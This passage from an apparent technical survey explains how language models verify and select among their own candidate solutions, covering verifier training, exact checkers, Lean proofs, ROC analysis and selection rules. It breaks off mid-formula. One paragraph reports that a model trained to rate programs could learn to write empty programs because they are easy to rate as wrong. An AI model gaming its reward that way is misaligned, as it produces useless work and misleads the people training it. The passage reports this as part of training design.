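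But an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. In the same study, three of four Qwen2 models gained essentially nothing on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, while the 72-billion-parameter model gained 17.0 points from a single-attempt accuracy of 8.8%. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* objects more generally that the argument from computational complexity should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that they retrieve approximate matches instead of computing. The Sudoku result fits a milder version of this objection, since only the largest model could use the easy check.

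### How much of the possible improvement a model recovers

Another way to measure self-verification is to let a model choose among its own candidates. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain did this with eight candidates for each of 86 AIME problems, whose whole-number answers a program can mark exactly. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct candidate for 47 problems (54.7%) and selected a correct one for 36 (41.9%).

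Jain describes this as recovering 36% of the headroom. Headroom is the distance from a baseline accuracy $b$ to coverage:

$$\frac{0.419 - b}{0.547 - b} = 0.36$$

Solving for $b$ gives a baseline of about 34.7%, presumably the accuracy of a single attempt. Self-selection therefore gained about 7 of a possible 20 percentage points. The result looks better if we count only the 47 problems that had a correct candidate. The model chose correctly on 36 of them, or 77%, while random choice would have been right on about 63%.

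Jain also concludes that the gap widens with capability, because the stronger of two models left more correct candidates unselected. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of its headroom. Two models are too few to show a trend, and these come from different companies and differ in much more than capability. The absolute gap can also grow while selection improves. A model that recovers 40% of 20 points leaves 12 unrecovered, and one that recovers 50% of 30 points leaves 15. Showing a trend would require more problems and several models, preferably from one family.

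The number of problems matters even more for Jain's other conclusion, that an external verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the solver. On the 86 problems, a stronger verifier from another model family raised accuracy over self-selection by 3.5 percentage points, or three problems, and a weaker verifier lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems.

Other results suggest that weaker verifiers can help. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used Gemini-2.5-Flash to select among eight candidates from the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro, and GPT-5-mini to select among candidates from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B. The verifiers compared candidates in pairs, one aspect at a time, and beat majority voting and two other selection methods in 14 of 15 combinations of solver and task. This shows that a smaller model of the same family can be worth using, but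 the comparison didn't include self-selection, so it doesn't show that Gemini-3.1-Pro would have chosen worse.

How a model checks its own answers also matters. *FineVerify* (2026) tests this on questions that require searching for information. When GPT-5-mini made several narrow judgments about each of its answers and a fixed rule combined them, it averaged 90.7%, 2.2 points more than with best-of-N.

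A much stronger verifier may be solving the question itself and then picking the candidate that agrees with its answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this with questions about videos. Selection contributed 19.3 points when the verifier was Phi-3.5, which answered 32.5% of the questions correctly on its own, but only 7.9 points when it was GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 54.1%. Before paying for a strong verifier, it is worth testing whether the same model would do as well by answering the question directly.

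### Training a model to check its own solutions

The experiments so far mostly used models without further training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model when its final answer matches a known one. This reward doesn't depend on how well the model judges solutions, so it doesn't directly train the model to judge them better.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained a model to solve problems and judge solutions at the same time. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, a program marks them against the known answer, and training makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely. The solutions are also stored, and the model later judges some of them. Old solutions are removed so that the model practises on the kind of mistakes it currently makes.

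A reward of 1 for each right verdict proved ineffective. Correct solutions soon dominated the store, so accepting everything earned most of the reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on $p$, the share of correct solutions in the group. Accepting a correct solution earns $2(1-p)$, rejecting a wrong one earns $2p$, and a mistaken verdict earns nothing. For a verifier with rates $t$ and $f$, the average reward is

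$$pt \cdot 2(1-p) + (1-p)(1-f) \cdot 2p = 2p(1-p)(1 + t - f).$$

A model that accepts every solution now earns the same amount as one that rejects every solution, half of what it would earn with perfect verdicts. To earn more, the model has to increase $t - f$, which is Youden's $J$. The factor $p(1-p)$, which also appears in verifier gain, gives the most weight to problems with a mixture of right and wrong solutions.

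With 16 candidates per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 57.7% on AIME 2024 when its own verdicts weighted the vote, compared with 52.0% for plain majority voting. Best-of-N with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 46.3%. Zhang and colleagues think the reward model did badly because it had not seen solutions like these in training. If so, a verifier should not only differ from the solver, as Lu and colleagues advise, but also be familiar with the kind of solution it judges. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the weighted vote scored 3.0 points higher than plain voting on AIME 2024 but 2.7 points lower on AIME 2025.

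The verdicts remained weak. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions with 87.2% accuracy, but it solved 83.6% of the problems, so accepting every solution would have been about 84% accurate. The smaller model's verdicts on AIME 2024 were 56.7% accurate, and rejecting every solution would have done about as well. The weighted vote could still improve because it used the model's probability of answering "yes", which can rank candidates usefully even when the verdicts are poor.

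Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of training. They took three Qwen2.5 models and trained one copy of each only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. They then tested all of them as judges of solutions from another model:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
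| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The two smaller models did not get better at judging solutions when they got better at solving problems. In the largest model, practice at solving helped almost as much as practice at judging, so the asymmetry may not hold for larger models. Chen and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

The reverse effect, of judging practice on solving, was stronger. Averaged over six benchmarks, the copies trained only to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve. The largest copy trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained to solve. The labels for judging come from the known answers, so the model still learns which answers are right, which makes these results less surprising. Solving practice also helped little. When the smallest model voted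 on MATH-500, it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solving practice and 55.2% after judging practice. Alternating between the two tasks gave the best average for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

A label of "right" or "wrong" doesn't show a verifier where a solution went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get a more detailed signal from the model itself. A model that misses the flaw in its own solution can often find it when given a reference solution. They give the reference to one copy of the model, the teacher, but not to another, the student. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's for the same text. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the student works without references.

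In their tests, Qwen3-8B solved a problem, the verifier either accepted the solution or returned feedback, and the solver tried again, for up to 20 rounds. On problems that the solver originally got right in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, the trained verifier about doubled accuracy, to 5.5%. Several simpler methods did much worse:

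- Rewarding right verdicts alone helped only marginally.
- Having GPT-5.2 grade the verifier's feedback, as an extra reward, had little effect.
- Training the student to copy feedback that the teacher had written had no benefit. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to a mismatch, since the student practises on the teacher's text but later has to continue its own.

The largest improvement was on science questions that the solver never answered correctly in the initial sampling. Accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with the untrained model checking itself and 21.0% with the trained verifier. A Qwen3 model about 30 times larger scored 8.0%, but it had no verifier and no further rounds, so the comparison does not control for computation.

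These gains come from both better verdicts and better feedback, but only better verdicts help a procedure that only selects a candidate. To measure the effect of feedback alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones. Trained feedback then improved results by 3.2 points more than untrained feedback did on the easier of the two sets of mathematics problems. The trained verifier also improved selection among independent candidates for all three solvers they tested.

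Their work also supports the idea that checking improves solving. They used the verifier's feedback to further train a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. On the easier set, the accuracy of its first attempts, written before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while the same number of extra ordinary training steps added nothing. The solver could get much of this improvement without the specially trained verifier. Averaged over both sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the solver gave itself feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier.

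Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used reference solutions in a similar way to train a separate verifier from the same base model as the solver. A small model compared each solution with the reference and wrote a critique, and the researchers kept only critiques that reached the right verdict. With 16 candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, a verifier trained to copy these critiques did no better than majority voting (55.5% against 55.7%). Reinforcement learning on verdicts then raised accuracy to 58.2%. For a 7-billion-parameter solver, the finished verifier improved on voting by only 1.2 points. Both teams found that copying good critiques is not enough and that the verifier also needs training on critiques it writes itself.

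### What an external checker settles

All these training methods need problems with known answers, and the resulting verifiers still accept wrong solutions. A program that checks solutions by fixed rules does not share the solver's errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much an exact check improves accuracy, using a small model on GSM8K with 32 candidates per problem. Accuracy was 20.9% with a single attempt, 45.5% with majority voting, and 77.2% with selection by an exact checker, which equals coverage.

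The advantage disappears quickly as the checker becomes less accurate. When the researchers reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%. With 30% reversed, it was 28.7%, well below the accuracy of voting, which needs no checker. Selecting with a checker that looked only at the format of the answer gave 21.3%, about the same as not selecting. That checker followed a fixed rule, but the rule had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

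This exact checker compared each answer with the known one, which isn't available outside a benchmark. Tests for computer programs are a practical substitute. They show whether a program gives the expected output on the inputs tested, but not on other inputs. Someone also has to know the expected output. If the solver writes the tests, the same misreading of the task can appear in both the program and the tests, and the incorrect program will pass.

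In Lean, a widely used language for formal mathematics, a small program called a proof checker verifies every step of a proof. If it accepts the proof, the statement being proved follows from the definitions and axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. A rejection is less informative because the statement may be false, or it may be true and the proof may have a gap that someone could repair. Solutions in ordinary language must also first be translated into Lean, and a failed translation can eliminate a correct candidate.

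The checker can't tell whether the formal statement means what the original question meant. For the jacket that costs 80 euros, falls by 25% and then rises by 25%, a correct translation is

$$80 - \tfrac{80}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(80 - \tfrac{80}{4}\right) = 75,$$

and Lean will accept a proof of it. It will also accept a proof that $80 - \frac{80}{4} + \frac{80}{4} = 80$. That statement is true, but it takes the second 25% from the original price, which is the mistake in one of the wrong candidates. If the solver translates its own solution, it may make the same mistake in the translation and end up with a verified proof of the wrong answer.

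Translation can also introduce errors that the solution did not contain. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 90 divided by 4 is 22. If the jacket costs 90 euros and the translator declares prices to be whole numbers, Lean will accept a proof that the final price is 85 euros, though the correct price is 84.375. If the assumptions in a statement contradict each other, any conclusion has a valid proof. A person or a separate verifier therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the question. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because it involves only the statement and the definitions used in it.

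## Choosing the rule that selects the answer

Whoever checks the candidates, the procedure still needs a rule that turns votes, verdicts or scores into one answer. Each rule uses different information, so an error that ruins one may be harmless to another. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the jacket problem (80 euros, down 25%, then up 25%, correct answer 75) and a verifier gives each a score between 0 and 1:

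| Final answer | Candidates | Scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (wrong) | 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 75 (correct) | 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 72 (wrong) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

### Five rules on the same candidates

| Rule | Information it uses | Answer here | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Final answers only | 80 | A wrong answer more common than the right one |
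| Accept or reject, threshold 0.5 | Whether each score passes | 75, three times in four | Wrong candidates above the threshold |
| Highest score | The top score | 72 | One overrated wrong candidate |
| Weighted vote | Final answers and all scores | 75 | Middling scores for a common wrong answer |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two candidates looks better | Depends on the judge | A steady preference for a plausible mistake, or for whichever solution comes first |

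A weighted vote adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. The 0.9 for the solution ending in 72 doesn't change the result here, because no other solution ends in 72. But if the verifier had also wrongly given each of the four solutions ending in 80 a score of 0.6, 80 would have won with a sum of 2.4. The highest-score rule returns 72 in both cases.

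Whether the accept-or-reject rule passes a solution depends on the threshold. At 0.85, only the solution ending in 72 passes. A strict threshold also requires further attempts to replace the ones it rejects. Iyengar tested this on real software issues from SWE-bench Verified and found that, with one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The threshold may also need resetting when the solver changes. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared.

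### The ROC curve

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots a scoring verifier's true-accept rate $t$ against its false-accept rate $f$ at every threshold. At the lowest threshold, the verifier accepts everything, so both rates are 1 and the curve is at the top right. Raising the threshold moves along the curve to the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing.

A verifier with only two scores, high and low, makes the curve easy to calculate. Suppose candidates for one problem fall into these groups:

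| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong | 5% | 65% | 70% |

If the verifier accepts only high scores, $t$ is 10/30, or 0.33, and $f$ is 5/70, or 0.07. The curve therefore runs steeply from the origin to (0.07, 0.33), then more gently to (1, 1).

Rejection sampling with this threshold returns the first high-scoring candidate, which is correct 10 times in 15, or 67% of the time. Since 15% of candidates score high, this takes 6.7 attempts on average. The general formula for the average is $1/(tp + f(1-p))$.

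Best-of-N returns a high-scoring candidate if there is one among the $N$, and otherwise picks a low-scoring one at random. The chance that all $N$ score low is $0.85^N$, and 20 in 85 low-scoring candidates are correct, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{10}{15}\left(1 - 0.85^N\right) + \frac{20}{85}\,0.85^N.$$

| $N$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 30% | 36% | 44% | 55% | 63% | 66% | 67% |
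| Coverage | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% | >99% | >99% | 100% |

*ROC-n-reroll* gives the formula for any score that is either discrete or has a continuous density:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1-p)\,N \int_0^1 \psi(f)^{N-1}\, df, \qquad \psi(f) = (1-p)(1-f) + p\,(1-t(f)).$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the chance that a random candidate scores below the threshold whose false-accept rate is $f$. The subtracted term is the chance that a wrong candidate wins. Each of the $N$ candidates is wrong with probability $1-p$, and a wrong candidate wins only if the other $N-1$ all score below it. The integral averages over how highly the wrong candidate scores compared with other wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, the formula reduces to coverage.

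With two candidates, picking the higher-scoring one gives an accuracy of $p + 2p(1-p)(A - \tfrac12)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of a single candidate and $A$ is the area under the ROC curve. $A$ is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example, $A$ is 0.63, so a second candidate raises accuracy by 5.5 points.

### Why both rules reach the same limit

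Acceptance multiplies a candidate's odds of being correct by $t/f$. As the threshold rises, $t$ and $f$ both shrink, and their ratio approaches the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. With slope $r$, the accuracy of rejection sampling approaches

$$\frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}.$$

Best-of-N approaches the same value, because with many candidates the winner's score is almost always close to the highest score the verifier gives. The slope in the example is 0.33/0.07, or about 4.7, so accuracy under both rules levels off at 67%. This result requires independent candidates and a curve that is smooth near the origin. If some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, both rules can reach 100%.

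Rejection sampling needs less computation to reach the same accuracy. In the example, it is 67% accurate after an average of 6.7 attempts, while best-of-7 is only 53% accurate. Best-of-7 draws six more candidates even if the first one scores high, and in the 32% of cases where all seven score low, it must return one of them.

The August 2026 version of *ROC-n-reroll* limits this advantage to problems on which the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The curve is concave when a solution with a higher score is always at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score. The comparison also matches average compute, so some problems will take many more attempts than others.

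In practice, rejection sampling usually has a maximum number of attempts. If it returns nothing after eight rejections, its accuracy in the example is 49%, below the 55% of best-of-8. If it returns the last rejected candidate instead, it matches the accuracy of best-of-8 while drawing only 4.9 candidates on average. Best-of-N still has one practical advantage, because it can generate all its candidates at the same time.

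*ROC-n-reroll* tested the formulas on a few GSM8K questions, using 1,000 solutions to each question that language models had scored from 0 to 10. The predictions closely matched simulated runs of both rules. This match is stronger evidence that the formulas are correct than that they can forecast accuracy, because the ROC curves and the simulations came from the same 1,000 solutions. On all of GSM8K and MATH-500, with candidates from Qwen3-1.7B, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N at the same average number of candidates, but best-of-N caught up as that number grew.

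### Why results with few candidates don't predict results with many

With few candidates, accuracy depends mainly on how well the verifier filters out clearly bad solutions. The top right of the ROC curve measures this for rejection sampling, and the area under the whole curve measures it for best-of-2. With many candidates, accuracy depends only on the bottom left of the curve. A verifier's performance at one end of the curve can be almost independent of its performance at the other.

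Suppose that in the two-score example, one candidate in 1,000 receives an even higher score. A set of eight contains such a candidate only 0.8% of the time, so the accuracy of best-of-8 changes by less than 1 percentage point. A set of 5,000 contains at least one over 99% of the time, so accuracy approaches 100% if these rare candidates are all correct and 0% if they are all wrong. A measurement of ordinary precision at $N = 8$ could not distinguish these two cases.

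*ROC-n-reroll* proves in general that results up to any fixed $N$ are compatible, to within any margin of error, with a best-of-N accuracy limit of 0% or 100%. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as $N$ grows, but the upper limit still can't be predicted. On one GSM8K question, verifiers of different sizes gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three candidates and then diverged. On the full benchmark, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few candidates, but a gap appeared with more.

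Iyengar's results show how much the reliability of a verifier's highest scores can vary between subjects. Weaver, a verifier that combines many reward models and judges into one score, selected a correct answer on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems with 4 to 64 candidates, while accept-or-reject selection with language-model judges reached about 81%. On GPQA's science questions, the candidate with the highest Weaver score was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for filtering with a single judge call per candidate.

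Forecasts are just as sensitive to the upper tail of the scores. Iyengar's prediction of the accuracy of highest-score selection on SWE-bench Verified was 5 percentage points too high with the measured upper tail and 7 points too low with that of a normal distribution. Someone planning to use best-of-100 therefore needs labels for candidates in roughly the top 1% of scores, and a labelled set of 1,000 candidates contains only about ten of these.

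### When the top scores tie

The highest-score rule also needs a single highest score, and language models often give several solutions the same top score. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) describes a programming problem for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. When the model scored each solution separately, it gave 12 of them the maximum of 10 out of 10, so at least eight wrong programs shared the top score. The selected program worked on the examples in the problem but was too slow for large inputs.

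Tied scores are common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of response pairs received identical scores, and the top-scoring response shared its score with at least one other 99% of the time.

A finer score can break some ties. The *ROC-n-reroll* experiments averaged five scores for each solution. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score, instead of only the score it writes. If the model writes 10 for two solutions but assigns that score a probability of 90% for one and 55% for the other, the probabilities break the tie.

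Another remedy is to show the judge two candidates at once. In the jacket problem, the solutions ending in 75 and 72 differ only in whether a quarter of 60 is 15 or 12, so comparing them shows the judge which line to check. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested direct comparison on pairs of responses whose separate scores tied but where a reference judgment preferred one. Direct comparison picked a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. The test covered choices between two responses, and errors can accumulate when a procedure combines many comparisons.

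Pairwise comparison introduces position bias, a tendency to prefer a solution because of where it appears in the prompt. Guan and Du run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and choose the winner at random if the two verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of calls. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) instead randomizes the order, which needs no extra calls and stops the bias from consistently favouring the same candidate, but the bias still adds noise to individual comparisons.

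### Spending comparisons where they help

Comparing every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons, and the total grows with the square of the number of candidates. *OpenDeepThink* compares each candidate with only four random others. It ranks them with a Bradley–Terry model instead of by share of wins, because some candidates face stronger opponents. The model gives each candidate a strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $1/(1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$, so a win over a strong opponent raises a candidate's rank more than a win over a weak one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* picks a few early leaders and compares every candidate with each leader. With three leaders among 16 candidates, this takes 42 comparisons after the leaders are known.

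Singh and colleagues run a two-stage tournament in which the model compares its own solutions in pairs. It rates both solutions from 1 to 10 in each comparison.

1. Random pairing gives every candidate an opponent. Candidates with too few comparisons then meet others with similar results so far, until each has reached a minimum number.
2. The procedure ranks the candidates and compares neighbours in the ranking that have not yet met, then updates the ranking and repeats. This resembles a Swiss-system chess tournament. Comparisons between closely ranked candidates are the most informative, because the outcome is least predictable.

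A candidate's rank depends on its weighted share of wins. Each comparison's weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum so that near-ties still count. If a candidate wins one comparison by 9 to 4 and loses another by 5 to 6, and both weights exceed the minimum, its score is $5/(5+1)$, or 0.83, compared with an unweighted share of 0.5.

With 16 candidates, the tournament was more accurate than having the same model score each candidate separately. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On 30 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the gains were 10.0 and 6.7 points, but these amount to only three and two more correct answers.

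The result on SWE-bench Lite is more convincing because it covers 300 real issues. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote eight patches for each one and judged them using only the issue description and the patches, without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of issues, scoring each patch separately resolved 28.3%, and the tournament resolved 33.3%.

The tournament can use up to three comparisons per candidate, while separate scoring uses one call, so part of the tournament's advantage could come from extra computation. When each method had 64 calls for writing and judging solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks with the tournament and 33% with separate scoring. But each comparison requires reading two solutions, so equal numbers of calls are not equal amounts of computation. Separate scoring also used its 64 calls to write 32 candidates and score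 each once, so the result doesn't show how well it would do with 16 candidates and an average of three scores each.

Much of the benefit may come from comparing candidates at all, rather than from how the tournament chooses the pairs. On the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% with the tournament and 72.5% with the same number of comparisons between random pairs, a difference of five problems. The tournament also beat the best result of a method in which the model repeatedly reads several candidates and writes new ones. The main baselines don't include majority voting, so the mathematics results don't show whether a simple vote would have done as well.

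### Training a model to compare its solutions

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them. Tests determine which programs are correct, and the model earns a reward for rating them accordingly. With the rating $v$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $y$ equal to 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for each program in a pair is

$$1 - |v - y| \ \text{ if } |v - y| \le 0.2, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

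The cutoff prevents the model from settling on a middling rating for every program. If the model trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, it can learn to write empty programs, because these are easy to rate correctly as wrong. Training therefore uses only pairs with at least one correct program.

The standard training run used eight attempts per problem, and the combined run used four attempts and four comparisons to keep the computation similar. On LiveCodeBench v5, with 16 candidates, the model trained on comparisons scored 53.9%, and one trained to score programs separately scored 47.4%. Each model selected answers with the method it was trained on.

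The advantage over standard training was smaller. When both models selected with the same tournament, the model trained on comparisons scored 3.6 points higher. Its single-attempt accuracy was also 2.9 points higher, so much of the advantage may come from better candidates rather than better selection. Training on comparisons between the model's current programs worked better than training on a fixed set written beforehand.

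### Combining votes with scores

Voting ignores the verifier, and highest-score selection ignores how many candidates agree. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* tests two combinations. One is the weighted vote. The other, pessimistic verification, gives each answer $a$ the value

$$\bar{s}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1},$$

where $\bar{s}_a$ is the average score of the $n_a$ candidates with that answer, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The penalty is largest for answers with little support. In the jacket example, 72 has the highest average score, 0.9, but its value after the penalty is 0.38. The correct answer, 75, has an average of 0.73 and a value of 0.47, so it wins.

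The verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to output a score without writing any reasoning. The solver was a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, and each rule chose from 32 candidates:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
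| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single attempt, and the scores add 0.5 to 2.5 points. Scoring takes only about 2% as much computation as writing the candidates, so even a small gain can be worthwhile. The reported margins of error, at most 0.6 points, come from redrawing candidates for the same problems. They don't include the uncertainty from having only 30 problems in each AIME set, where 2.2 points is less than one problem.

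On AIME, when the highest-scoring candidate was selected, accuracy stopped improving as the number of candidates grew, and sometimes fell. *ROC-n-reroll* shows that accuracy can fall only if the ROC curve is not concave on at least some problems. On those problems, some high-scoring candidates are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones, and the guarantee that rejection sampling beats best-of-N doesn't apply.

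Weighting votes by verifier scores corrects a wrong vote only when the scores favor the correct answer enough to make up for its smaller share of the votes. With many candidates, an answer's weighted total is proportional to its share of the votes times its average score. If half the attempts at the jacket problem end in 80 and a quarter end in the correct answer, 75, then 75 wins only if its average score is more than twice that of 80. Voting alone is as good when the verifier gives similar scores to all the leading answers, as it does when most candidates get 10 out of 10. It is nearly as good when the most common answer is already right on almost every problem that has a correct candidate. Programs rarely match word for word, so a simple vote over final answers isn't available for them.

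Adding votes to scores can also reduce accuracy. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, tested up to 64 candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on five mathematics benchmarks. On all five, majority voting was the least accurate method, and weighting votes by the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than choosing the candidate it scored highest. With a smaller verifier, the weighted vote did worse on the two hardest benchmarks. On one problem, that verifier gave its highest score to the only correct solution out of 16, but the weighted vote selected a wrong answer because no other candidate had reached the correct one.

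These results probably differ from those with the 32-billion-parameter solver because a weaker solver's most common answer is wrong more often, so agreement is weaker evidence. The verifiers also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. With a labelled set of problems, comparing all the score-based rules on the same candidates takes almost no extra work.

Any vote also depends on the program that decides whether two answers are the same, because a missed match splits the votes for one answer. When Kim and colleagues replaced an algebra program with a text-similarity comparison that was 89.4% accurate, the weighted vote's accuracy on the Omni-MATH benchmark fell from 32.1% to 30.1%. When they decided matches at random, it fell to 24.6%, about the accuracy of a single attempt.

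Their own verifier learns how much weight to give agreement. It is a small network that reads the solver's internal activations for all the candidates' answers together and estimates the probability that each is correct. On Omni-MATH it scored 34.8% with the algebra program and 33.6% with random matches. It consistently beat verifiers that judge one candidate at a time only when there were 16 or more candidates. It can't be used with models available only through a company's interface, because these don't expose their activations.

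## Deciding how many solutions to draw and how often to check each

When a verifier is imperfect, accuracy usually levels off as the model draws more solutions. How many are worth drawing depends on how high that limit is and how quickly accuracy approaches it. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, a short formula gives both.

### Success after N draws

Suppose a procedure draws $N$ candidates for one problem, checks each once, and returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the procedure gives no answer, which counts as a failure. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = tp$, and it is accepted, right or wrong, with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$. The verifier rejects all $N$ candidates with probability $(1-s)^N$. Otherwise, the returned candidate is correct with probability $a/s$, which is the verifier's precision on this problem.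 So the chance of success is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

Returning the first accepted candidate gives the same result, so the formula also applies to rejection sampling with at most $N$ attempts. Iyengar proves the formula and a longer version for candidates from several models.

For the verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, on a problem with $p = 0.3$, $a$ is 0.27 and $s$ is 0.41. The table also shows what happens if $f$ is half as large:

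| $N$ | 1 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, $f = 0.2$ | 27% | 58% | 66% | 66% |
| Success, $f = 0.1$ | 27% | 64% | 78% | 79% |
| Coverage | 30% | 76% | 97% | 100% |

A single draw is correct 30% of the time but succeeds only 27% of the time, because the verifier rejects a tenth of correct candidates and the procedure has no other candidate to return. With ten draws and $f = 0.2$, at least one candidate is correct in 97% of runs, but in nearly a third of all runs the user gets a wrong answer or none even though a correct candidate was drawn.

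With four candidates, drawing four more gives 65% accuracy and halving $f$ gives 64%. With ten candidates, drawing ten more adds 0.3 percentage points, while halving $f$ adds almost 13. A better verifier also makes more candidates worth drawing. Reaching 95% of the limit takes six draws at $f = 0.2$, eight at $f = 0.1$ and ten at $f = 0$.

The formula also implies that how strict a verifier should be depends on $N$. At $N = 1$, success is $tp$, so rejecting candidates can only hurt. At large $N$, only the ratio of $t$ to $f$ matters, so a strict verifier may be the best choice even if it rejects many correct candidates. Iyengar saw this change on SWE-bench Verified, where the best plan used no verifier with one patch per issue, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

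Success can keep rising for much longer over a whole benchmark than on a single problem. The public tests in CodeContests accept many wrong programs on a few problems but none on most, so on most problems the model succeeds once it draws a correct program. Iyengar's success rate there still rose from 11.0% to 15.3% when the budget per problem increased from 64 to 256 samples' worth of computation.

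### When a false accept has a cost

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first full account of this limit. They used the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, and the larger hidden test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden ones more often. If a strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than a weak model's precision (the share of its passing programs that are correct), the weak model can't match it with any number of samples. Several of the models they tested couldn't match GPT-4o for this reason.

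This is consistent with the finding that ordinary tests accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, because the two results concern different quantities. The "false positive rate" that Stroebl and colleagues measure is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision, not $f$. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. A weak model with $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0.02$ then has 15% wrong programs among those accepted, and a strong one with $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ has only 3%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the simpler case in which $f$ is the same for both models, where the weaker model's accepted answers always include a larger share of wrong ones. Iyengar's correlation between $f$ and model strength is a separate finding from Stroebl and colleagues' result, although he describes it as a replication.

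Accuracy treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a reward of 1, each false accept a penalty $c$, and no answer a reward of 0. For a single problem, the expected reward after $N$ draws is

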